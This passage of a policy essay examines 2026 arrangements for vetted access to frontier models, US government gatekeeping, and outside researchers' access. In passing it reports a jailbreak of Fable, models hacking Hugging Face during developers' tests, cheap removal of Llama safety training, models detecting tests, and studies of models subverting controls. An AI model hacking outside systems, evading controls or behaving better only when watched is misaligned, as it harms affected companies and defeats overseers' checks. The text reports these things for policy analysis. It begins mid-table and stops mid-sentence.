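| Who can apply | Organisations; individuals for the lowest tier | Organisations; individuals for Blue | Organisations, through a Google Cloud account team |
| What approval brings | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks, depending on tier | Blue: fewer refusals on some general models. Red: cybersecurity models as well | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and CodeMender |
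| Limit on users | None by default, 75 or 25, depending on tier | Approved internal users | Internal security teams |
| Who decides | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | OpenAI | Google |

### Who should draw the lines

Aspen Digital published a paper by four Comcast employees who think these decisions shouldn't rest with individual companies. Their model is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the set of norms under which researchers report software flaws privately and give the maker time to fix them. Before those norms existed, researchers sometimes published flaws immediately, and companies denied the flaws or treated the researchers as attackers. The Comcast group wants a public framework for early access to answer five questions:

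- Who is eligible?
- What must participants do in return?
- In what order does access widen?
- Who convenes and coordinates the process?
- Who defines the rules and the consequences of breaking them?

Anthropic's October rules answer the first question in detail, and their tiers partly answer the third. Google has published its priority groups but not the standard an applicant must meet. The answer to the last two questions is still mostly "the provider". Comcast has an interest in the answers because it runs communications networks, one of the sectors that private lists might miss, according to the paper. The questions are still good, and a provider could answer all of them without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

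Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers of access overseen by regulating bodies. The first, for learning, would consist of deliberately limited models that anyone could download and use anonymously. The second, for research and development, would require registration and identity checks that tighten as models get more capable. The third would be for the most capable models, which only vetted organisations could use, with full logging and no public weights. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would certify each model's tier. It would consider the model's capability, how autonomously it acts, how serious errors are in its field, and its declared use and safety record, then assign the highest tier that any of these indicates.

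That last rule looks too blunt. Fable 5.2 is as capable as Mythos 5.2, so it would probably be in the third tier and ordinary subscribers would lose it, even though Anthropic's filters already block the most dangerous requests. A good safety record could widen access only within a tier. A weak model sold for financial market operations would also be in the third tier because of its field.

Toh and Jain also want an international standards body for access, like the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical protocols. Companies follow those protocols because their equipment otherwise wouldn't work with everyone else's. A developer that ignored the access tiers wouldn't face a similar loss of compatibility, so governments would need to enforce the standards.

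### Testing the screen

The argument for vetting has three premises: some capabilities do great harm in the wrong hands, vetting separates honest applicants from malicious ones well enough, and a head start lets defenders fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models.

The first premise has good support in cybersecurity. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Anthropic benefits from a reputation for powerful models, but OpenBSD's maintainers have since patched the flaw, so that finding is hard to dismiss as marketing.

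To test the second with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 10 are malicious. The screen catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones.

| | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 malicious applicants | 1 | 9 |
| 9,990 honest applicants | about 9,490 | about 500 |

The screen cuts the share of malicious users from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. But more than 98% of the people it refuses are honest, so a refusal alone is a poor reason to think an applicant is malicious. A provider that shared its refusals with other companies as a blacklist would mostly be punishing innocent people.

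The screen refuses about 55 honest applicants for each attacker it stops. That is a good trade if one attacker with Mythos would do more harm than 55 defenders would prevent. A stricter screen that caught 95% of attackers but refused 20% of honest applicants would admit half an attacker fewer on average and turn away about 1,500 more honest people, or roughly 3,000 for each additional attacker stopped.

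The value of the screen also depends on how the harm adds up across attackers. If each attacker hits different victims, cutting 10 attackers to one removes about 90% of the damage. If the remaining attacker can sell what the model finds to the other nine, screening removes much less.

Anthropic's policy of letting people reapply after seven days helps both honest applicants and attackers. If attempts were independent, only about 25 of the 500 honest applicants would fail a second time, but an attacker with a 10% chance at each attempt would have a better than even chance of getting in by the seventh. Real attempts aren't independent, because reviewers can compare applications, and a firm without certificates will fail for the same reason twice. A provider should therefore check a fourth application more closely than a second.

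Verification error rates are hard to measure, because a provider learns that it admitted an attacker only if it catches them later. Approving an organisation also means trusting its staff and contractors. Fortune (2026) reported that people not on the approved list had gained access to Mythos Preview within weeks of its release.

The 500 honest applicants can still use Fable or Opus to review code and patch known flaws. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes another option, in which a security product runs Mythos in the background and gives the customer only a patch or an alert. The customer can't ask the model for an exploit, so the provider doesn't need to know as much about them. This seems the best way to reduce the harm from wrong refusals, at least for defensive work, but it doesn't help testers whose job is to write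 exploits.

### How long the head start lasts

In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. On that estimate, the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027. It would last 8 to 14 months for the April launch partners and 2 to 8 months for security teams that had to wait for the October tiers, minus the time taken to review their applications.

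A head start helps only if defenders use it to fix things. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 1,885 reported issues and 661 patches from its work on 65 open-source projects, and maintainers had accepted 458 of the patches. Only about a quarter of the issues had led to an accepted fix. Some of the rest may be false alarms or work in progress. Users also have to install a fix before it protects them. The third premise is true of well-staffed companies but doubtful for volunteer projects, which need money and people more than a better model.

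Open-weight models limit the head start regardless of vetting, because an attacker who can download a capable enough model doesn't need to apply for access. Safety training offers little protection in these models. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid a Llama model's safety training with less than $200 of computing. A provider that hosts its model can detect and stop similar attempts made through its interface.

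Open models also let honest users get round rationing. A tester whom Anthropic has refused can run one without asking anyone. So can a hospital that can't get enough Claude at busy times, if it has chips, and many companies have chips that sit idle much of the time. Open weights ease capacity scarcity as well as imposed scarcity, because they let people use hardware that providers can't reach. But open models trail the frontier, and users have to run them themselves. Flynn argues that smaller ones may struggle with complex repairs and leave teams to build their own tools, though Google has an interest here because it sells the alternative.

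Toh and Jain would keep frontier weights off the internet for this reason. That could lengthen the head start if every country with capable developers agreed to it. If only some agreed, defenders in those countries would lose the open models while attackers everywhere kept them. The better response to a short head start is probably to widen access sooner, starting with products that return only patches.

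### Incumbents and foreign defenders

Vetting can entrench companies that are already large. Of Anthropic's 11 launch partners, at least five (Amazon, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) are also its investors, and two others, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, compete with security firms that weren't on the list. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. The list may not reflect favouritism, since anyone who chose partners by how many people an attack could affect would pick big companies, but their smaller rivals lose sales either way.

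Anthropic's October rules help by letting anyone apply, but they also create a new conflict of interest. A start-up needs Anthropic's approval for each Mythos-based security product it wants to sell, while Anthropic sells its own Mythos-based scanner, Claude Security. A neutrality rule would matter here because it would require Anthropic to hold its own product to the published standard.

OpenAI is trying to offset larger organisations' advantage by committing $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to defenders with few resources, such as water systems, community banks and open-source maintainers. It is starting with the United States.

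Foreign defenders have the same complaint and less chance of a remedy. Euronext carried a report that the European Central Bank's chief supervisor had told banks to strengthen their defences against the new models, at a time when euro zone banks had no access to Mythos. According to The Next Web, European supervisors think hostile actors will eventually get such a model, so defenders need it too. Exclusion does more damage to the security of code that a bank wrote for itself, which no American partner will scan, than to that of shared software such as Linux, where a fix protects a bank in Frankfurt as well as one in New York.

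International access improved during 2026. Anthropic's June group covered more than 15 countries, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access. The top tier is still subject to review with the US government, so a foreign power company's request could depend on diplomacy as well as on its security.

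### When vetting hides a shortage of chips

A provider that is short of chips could use vetting to keep demand down without admitting it. The easiest way to check is to see whether it also sells the same model to the public. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same model at the same price, so serving a user of either should take about the same compute. A chip shortage therefore can't explain why Anthropic sells Fable to everybody and Mythos only to vetted users.

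In April 2026, Anthropic did not sell a public version of Mythos Preview. It planned to charge partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about three times the price of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic may have limited the release because of a chip shortage as well as the model's danger.

The form of a limit can also suggest whether it is meant for security or to save compute. Anthropic caps Red Team Access at 75 people per organisation and Specialized Access at 25. Those caps reduce the number of accounts that someone could steal or misuse, but one user running many agents can use more compute than 75 who ask occasional questions. A provider worried about capacity would cap tokens, which Anthropic does separately by letting Max and Ultra subscribers use no more than half their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable combined. Slow reviews come from a shortage of reviewers,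 which more chips wouldn't fix.

Vetting also can't divide capacity among the applicants who pass. If only the trading firm and the hospital in the example qualified, they would still want 1,200 units between them and the provider would still have 1,000. The provider would need a price, a queue or a priority rule to decide how much each gets. Providers should therefore tell applicants whether they were refused because they failed the checks or because capacity was short, and those who pass but have to wait for chips should get a place in a queue.

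## Governments as gatekeepers

Anthropic decides most applications for Mythos itself, but the US government has a say over access to the top tier. In 2026 US officials also gained influence over who could use other frontier models, and when, mostly without a new law.

### June to August 2026

In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the labs cooperated partly to avoid harsher measures. Officials were also drafting an executive order on reviewing models before release. Tom's Hardware cites reports that an early draft would have made the review mandatory. The final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

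President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers that take part give the government access to these models for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get them next.

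The order's 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though press reports usually describe them as a delay before public release. The partners' period of early access has no time limit, so a public release could come much more than a month after the government first sees the model. The order rules out mandatory licensing. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a security firm left off a partner list can't use it to sue.

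Ten days later, on the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it had launched on 9 June, for every foreign national, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that day. A provider that doesn't know its users' nationalities has no other quick way to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationalities, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

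The letter didn't explain the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. The technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. If so, the shutdown did little to stop attackers, who could switch models, but it took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders. However, Anthropic was defending its own product, and the officials may have known more than they told the company.

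Anthropic got permission to restore access after weeks of negotiation. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government first worked with the company to strengthen the models' security.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a "small group of trusted partners" at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes Sam Altman calling this "bad news", because OpenAI had planned an open launch. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reports that officials approved access case by case. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and the public got the model the next day. The delay lasted only 13 days, but OpenAI had just watched Anthropic lose two models, so it is hard to know how freely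 OpenAI agreed.

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would now need explicit government approval for the partner lists of their cybersecurity programmes. An unnamed White House official responded that companies take part voluntarily and that the White House doesn't approve AI model releases. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* argues that the official position doesn't match what happened to Fable and GPT-5.6.

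The two accounts don't quite contradict each other, because the official was talking about releases and CNBC's sources about partner lists. The June order calls for a clearinghouse, but only to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and distribute patches. Any role in choosing users would have to come from the separate passage on trusted partners, which only invites developers to collaborate. Under the rules Anthropic published in October, the government takes part only in decisions on the top tier. Either CNBC's sources described a broader requirement than the government imposed, or the requirement had narrowed by October.

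Officials showed the review framework to more than a dozen companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Fortune (2026) reports that the thresholds and the list of trusted partners are also secret. The framework leaves out open-weight models, at least for now, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its criteria. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the text published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Companies that know the threshold can plan releases around it, which gives them an advantage over start-ups that may learn of it only when officials contact them.

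### What is in force in December 2026

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Since then the administration has added safety commitments but no publicly known rules on access.

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to outside audits and stronger internal controls. Trump called it "morally binding". The White House announced no way to enforce it, Trump still opposes federal legislation, and Congress is at an impasse (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its first official meeting,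 on 15 October, began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The period ends on 12 February 2027.

In early December the White House published the companies' first deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company should form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. An auditor might find a model unsafe to sell, but these commitments do not determine who may buy it.

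| Measure | Began | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on early government access | 2 June | In force, voluntary |
| Export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | Access restored after weeks; newer versions on sale |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | 26 June | Ended on 9 July |
| Gold Eagle clearinghouse | July | Launched; its role in partner lists is disputed |
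| Review framework for closed models | August | Voluntary; the government has not announced its terms |
| Joint commitment by six companies | September | Voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December |

### Export control, procurement and voluntary agreement

Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain technology abroad. It also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, which is how the June letter could cover Anthropic's own staff. The department can act in a day, without a hearing. Congress has exempted the department's decisions from most of the court review that federal agencies ordinarily face, although companies can still bring constitutional claims.

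Export control is a crude way to keep a model from criminals, because it sorts people by nationality. Taken literally, the June letter would have let an American hacker keep using Fable but cut off a hospital in Oslo. The controls generally don't cover published technology, so the government can't use them to recall open weights. It is debatable whether they cover ordinary use of a hosted model, since the weights stay on the provider's machines and the user receives only answers. In 2009 the department advised that selling remote computing capacity was a service outside its export rules. Anthropic complied with the directive at once instead of testing this in court.

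The government can also set conditions for the models it buys. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a national security directive, issued around the time of the June order, with deadlines for securing, buying and deploying AI across the military and intelligence agencies. Purchasing conditions bind only companies that want the government's business, and they don't stop a provider from selling the same model to someone else.

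Voluntary agreements need no statute, so officials can change them as quickly as the models change. A company can refuse in theory, but the government has other powers it could use. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls the result a "soft compliance" system, in which a company can't really refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes how much machinery it sets up. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House publicly urged Meta in June to submit its models, as its rivals had.

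An informal government request can be worse for customers than a licensing rule. A regulator that refuses a licence normally has to issue a decision, which the people affected may be able to appeal. When officials ask a provider to keep its launch small, excluded customers have no decision to appeal. The neutrality rule that Ramzanali and Rajan proposed would allow a provider to obey laws, warrants and court orders. An informal request is none of these, so a provider that dropped some customers to please officials might break the rule. As a useful side effect, officials would have to put their demands into a legal form that a court could examine.

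### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the cases above, the government wanted a provider to serve fewer people, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over conditions on the military's own use of Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

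A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, and the Pentagon did sign a contract with OpenAI. But it also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers whose products might let an adversary sabotage or spy on military systems. The designation is a stronger use of procurement power than switching suppliers, because it can also affect whether other defence contractors use Anthropic's products.

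Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because officials had designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

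The majority's reasoning could apply to any company that hosts and updates its own model, since every such company can change how its model behaves. Structured access depends on the same power, and the government relied on it in June, when Anthropic could switch off Fable within hours of receiving a letter. An army has good reason to worry that a supplier could do the same during a war. It could deal with that risk by running a fixed copy on its own machines or contracting for guaranteed service, without labelling the company a threat to everyone who supplies the military.

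If Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons applied to every customer, the Pentagon was asking for an exemption, which a neutrality rule would not have given it. The rule would not have protected Anthropic either, because it binds providers but leaves buyers free to choose.

### Foreign states and firms

The June directive showed that allied users could lose a frontier model overnight if Washington wished, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI. Anthropic had widened access to Mythos abroad on the day Trump signed the executive order. European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit a few days after the directive but reached no agreement on access.

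Allies are still cooperating with Washington. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure AI supply chains, while the White House was restricting their access to models. An Emirati official asked that "trusted partners and strategic partners" help set the controls instead of having the rules imposed on them.

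Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. RUSI contrasts the published legal basis for these powers with the secret American threshold. But the Commission can use them only to inspect a model or keep it off the European market, so it can't use them to make an American company sell to a Frankfurt bank when Washington forbids it.

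Another response is to depend less on American models. Britain has a project to build a "sovereign" frontier model, and Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. RUSI doubts that many countries can become fully independent, but open models still offer some security, because no government can switch off a copy that a hospital already runs. The hospital would have to accept a weaker model than American hospitals use.

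Leicht proposes that allied countries offer American companies good terms for building data centres, such as subsidised electricity, in return for a contractual guarantee of permanent access to frontier models. A company that broke the promise would lose the power supply to its data centre. If the US government tried to cut a country off, its own technology companies would oppose it to protect their investments.

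The host's threat to cut a data centre's power is limited because much of the investment is in chips, which the company can move. If chips made up $6 billion of a $10 billion centre, the company would risk losing at most $4 billion and some time, unless the host also seized the equipment. The host would also lose the computing capacity. A guarantee also offers little protection against a government order, because most contracts allow a company to obey one. Lobbying takes weeks, while the June directive took effect within hours. Leicht admits that the incentives would have to cover the investors' risk.

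The proposal would work better against capacity scarcity. A country with local data centres and a contract for part of their output has a claim to chips when they are scarce. Leicht thinks this may matter because Washington might give American firms priority in buying American-made tokens. In the three-buyer example, suppose the trading firm is foreign. If American buyers go first, the hospital takes 300 units, the students take 200, and the firm gets the remaining 500. If the government bans foreign buyers, the firm gets nothing and 500 units go unused.

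China is also tightening control over AI exports. On 16 October it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licences for new open-source exports. The Chinese commerce ministry says most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

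The Chinese draft and the US directive restrict nearly opposite things. Under the Chinese draft, a foreign customer could keep using a restricted model hosted in China but might not get a copy to run at home. The US directive stopped foreigners from using a hosted model in June, and two months later open weights were still outside the review framework. A country that relies on Chinese open models is safe from a sudden cut-off but can't be sure of getting the next version.

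### The case for state control and the case against

Supporters of state control can point out that governments know things companies don't, such as which groups are planning attacks and which flaws they already exploit. A government can also organise repairs across an economy. The June order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. A company choosing prestigious partners might miss these organisations. According to IAPP, citing a Politico report, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth led a faction in the administration that wanted tighter restrictions because foreign adversaries might turn models like Mythos into weapons.

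Companies also have a financial reason to release a model too early. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It objected mostly to how the government used its power in the June directive.

Another argument for control is that the companies have failed to contain their own models. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents. These incidents are a good reason for outside inspection but a weak one for restricting customers, because the models got out during the companies' own tests.

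Anthropic argues against state control on the grounds that no provider can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak, so a government that recalls models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases. This seems right, and a better test would be how much more harm an attacker could do with a model than with others already available.

The availability of other models is a problem for the whole policy. On the day CNBC reported the new approval rules, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, complained that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules". One benchmark doesn't show that Kimi K3 was as good at hacking. But if rivals are six to nine months behind, as Leicht estimates, a 30-day government review uses up a ninth to a sixth of the time other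 defenders have to prepare. The exemption for open models makes this worse, because officials don't review the models that nobody can withdraw after release.

Secret rules also make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines the White House naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excluding its Democratic counterpart. It offers no evidence that this has happened and concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Under such a law, Anthropic could have asked a judge in June to examine the jailbreak, and other companies would have learned what standard they had to meet.

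There is also a conflict of interest inside the government, because the NSA both defends American systems and breaks into foreign ones using unpatched flaws. Leicht points out that such an agency would want to know which of its secret flaws a new model can find, so that it can use them before others fix them. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models count as covered. The Commerce Department has its own centre for evaluating AI models, but the order gives it no named role. If the decision moved there, the NSA could still advise on threats but would not decide which models the government sees first.

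## What safety researchers need from access

A university group that studies whether frontier models deceive their users faces the same barriers as everyone else: the price, the provider's checks and sometimes the US government. Even with an account, it may not be able to do its work. It also needs enough compute to run its experiments, deep enough access to see what it is studying, and permission to run tests that the provider's terms usually forbid. People call all of these "access", which causes confusion because a provider can grant one and withhold the others. For example, a free subscription doesn't let a researcher look inside a model.

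### From chat to internal states

Depth of access is how much of a model a user can reach. Each step down the table lets researchers answer questions they could only guess at with less access.

| Depth | What researchers can do | Studies that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Type questions and read answers | A first look at a new model |
| Programming interface | Send thousands of prompts automatically | Measuring what a model can do and how often it misbehaves |
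| Probabilities and raw reasoning | See how likely each word was, and read the model's working | Checking whether a model's stated reasons match its behaviour |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Finding out what it can do once it stops refusing |
| Reading internal states | Record the numbers it computes on the way to an answer | Interpretability, which tries to explain how a model works |
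| Changing internal states or weights | Alter those numbers and watch what happens | Testing whether such an explanation is right |

The last two levels, reading a model's internal states and changing them, differ more than they seem to. Suppose researchers notice a pattern in those states that appears whenever the model is being tested. Reading the states shows only that the pattern and the tests occur together. To learn whether the pattern makes the model behave better in tests, the researchers have to suppress it and see whether the good behaviour stops.

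*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) reviewed published papers and interviewed researchers to find out what access different kinds of research needed. Most evaluations needed only to send prompts and collect answers, preferably after some fine-tuning. Interpretability often required both reading and changing internal states. Some researchers had dropped projects on behaviour that only the strongest models show because they couldn't get suitable access. The paper recommended an interface for trusted researchers, with output probabilities, fine-tuning, related models of different sizes, and versions that stay available after newer models come out. The interface would also show researchers which model they were using. This matters because some of Fable 5's safeguards sent risky questions to a weaker model, so a researcher asking those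 questions could have measured the wrong model.

Mozilla's 2024 map of the companies' programmes for outside researchers mostly covered interfaces, credits and legal protection. Since then, the question of access has widened from the model to the company that makes it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the July hack of Hugging Face grew out of events much earlier in development, while outsiders usually tested the final version. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, adds that a model can do harm inside the company before release, and that the risk depends on the company's monitoring as well as on the model. Models can also detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it was in 2023.

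Open models give full access to anyone with the hardware. A group developing a new interpretability method can usually do so on an open model, even one a year behind the frontier. But the group can't use that model to find out whether Fable hides its intentions, or whether Anthropic's monitors would detect this.

### What a research credit buys

Providers have mostly met the need for compute with credits, which pay for ordinary requests at ordinary depth. In 2025 OpenAI's researcher programme offered up to $1,000 per project, and Anthropic ran a similar programme for safety researchers. At the current list price of Fable 5.2, $1,000 buys 25 million output tokens.

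A $1,000 grant is plenty for a study of short answers but little for a study of agents. Suppose a group gives an agent 100 tasks and runs each one 10 times, because one run isn't enough to estimate how often a model cheats. If each run produces 50,000 tokens, the experiment costs $2,000, not counting input tokens. Running it under four sets of instructions costs $8,000, eight times the grant. A batch discount won't help much, because an agent has to wait for each reply before taking its next step.

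### Permission to break the rules

Testing a safeguard means trying to get around it, which providers' terms generally prohibit. A researcher who finds a way to make a model give instructions for a weapon has done useful work but has apparently broken the contract. The provider can sue or close the account, ending the study partway through.

Security researchers have faced legal risk for decades and have won only partial protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it isn't clear that it covers a test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. US copyright law also bans breaking digital locks. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on generative AI, reasoning that the researchers' main obstacle was the companies'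 control over accounts.

That year, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies offer two "safe harbours". The legal one would be a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. The technical one would be a promise not to suspend their accounts, and universities or other independent bodies could help decide who qualifies.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, goes furthest. It commits signatories to give independent evaluators of the riskiest models "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Signatories should also give some outside evaluators free access after release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards, and must not retaliate against them legally or technically. Evaluators must not disrupt the service, take users' data or endanger the public.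 The company can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 working days.

On paper, the code covers compute, depth and permission. But companies don't have to sign it, and signatories choose the evaluators and write the selection criteria. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) also points out that the code doesn't define "sufficient".

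### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two providers gave small teams of outsiders much deeper access than any credit programme does. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, were getting "employee-like" access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

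METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

The first big test of these terms came three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR also reports that for this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider right than the one it described in October. As a result, readers can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

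Sam Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors, each with a narrower job:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will examine whether training rewards models for subverting controls, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would give it away.
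- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run it sets its own priorities.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives it six weeks and says plainly that the access is not comparable to an employee's.
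- Goodfire, an interpretability company, is analysing models' internal states, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge and that Goodfire's part looks like contract work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman promised.

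OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who come in and decides on each request for further access. Transluce will study one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish anything about such models, which are the ones the public knows least about. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and both Apollo and Transluce can explain how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce's full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

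| Arrangement | Scope | Publication | Who controls how long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | METR's own reports, with redactions | Anthropic |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models subvert controls | Two reports, with redactions | OpenAI and Apollo agreed on four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests | One report on released models only, with redactions | OpenAI and Transluce agreed on six weeks |
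| European Commission | General-purpose models sold in the EU | The Commission decides, but must protect trade secrets | The Commission |

Unlike the others, the access in the last row rests on law. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, including its source code, when it can't establish compliance from documents or needs to investigate a serious risk. It can appoint independent experts and fine a provider that refuses. A provider can't end an evaluation just because it dislikes the direction. However, the Commission uses this power for enforcement, so academics can't invoke it for their own research.

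### What deeper access puts at risk

Providers say they limit how deeply researchers can access models partly for security, and their concern has some basis. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and copies soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for RUSI, with support from Google, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Its centrepiece is an Access–Risk Matrix, which lists types of access down one side and types of security failure along the other. A rating is high if an attack would be much harder without that type of access, medium if the access helps substantially, and low if it helps only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

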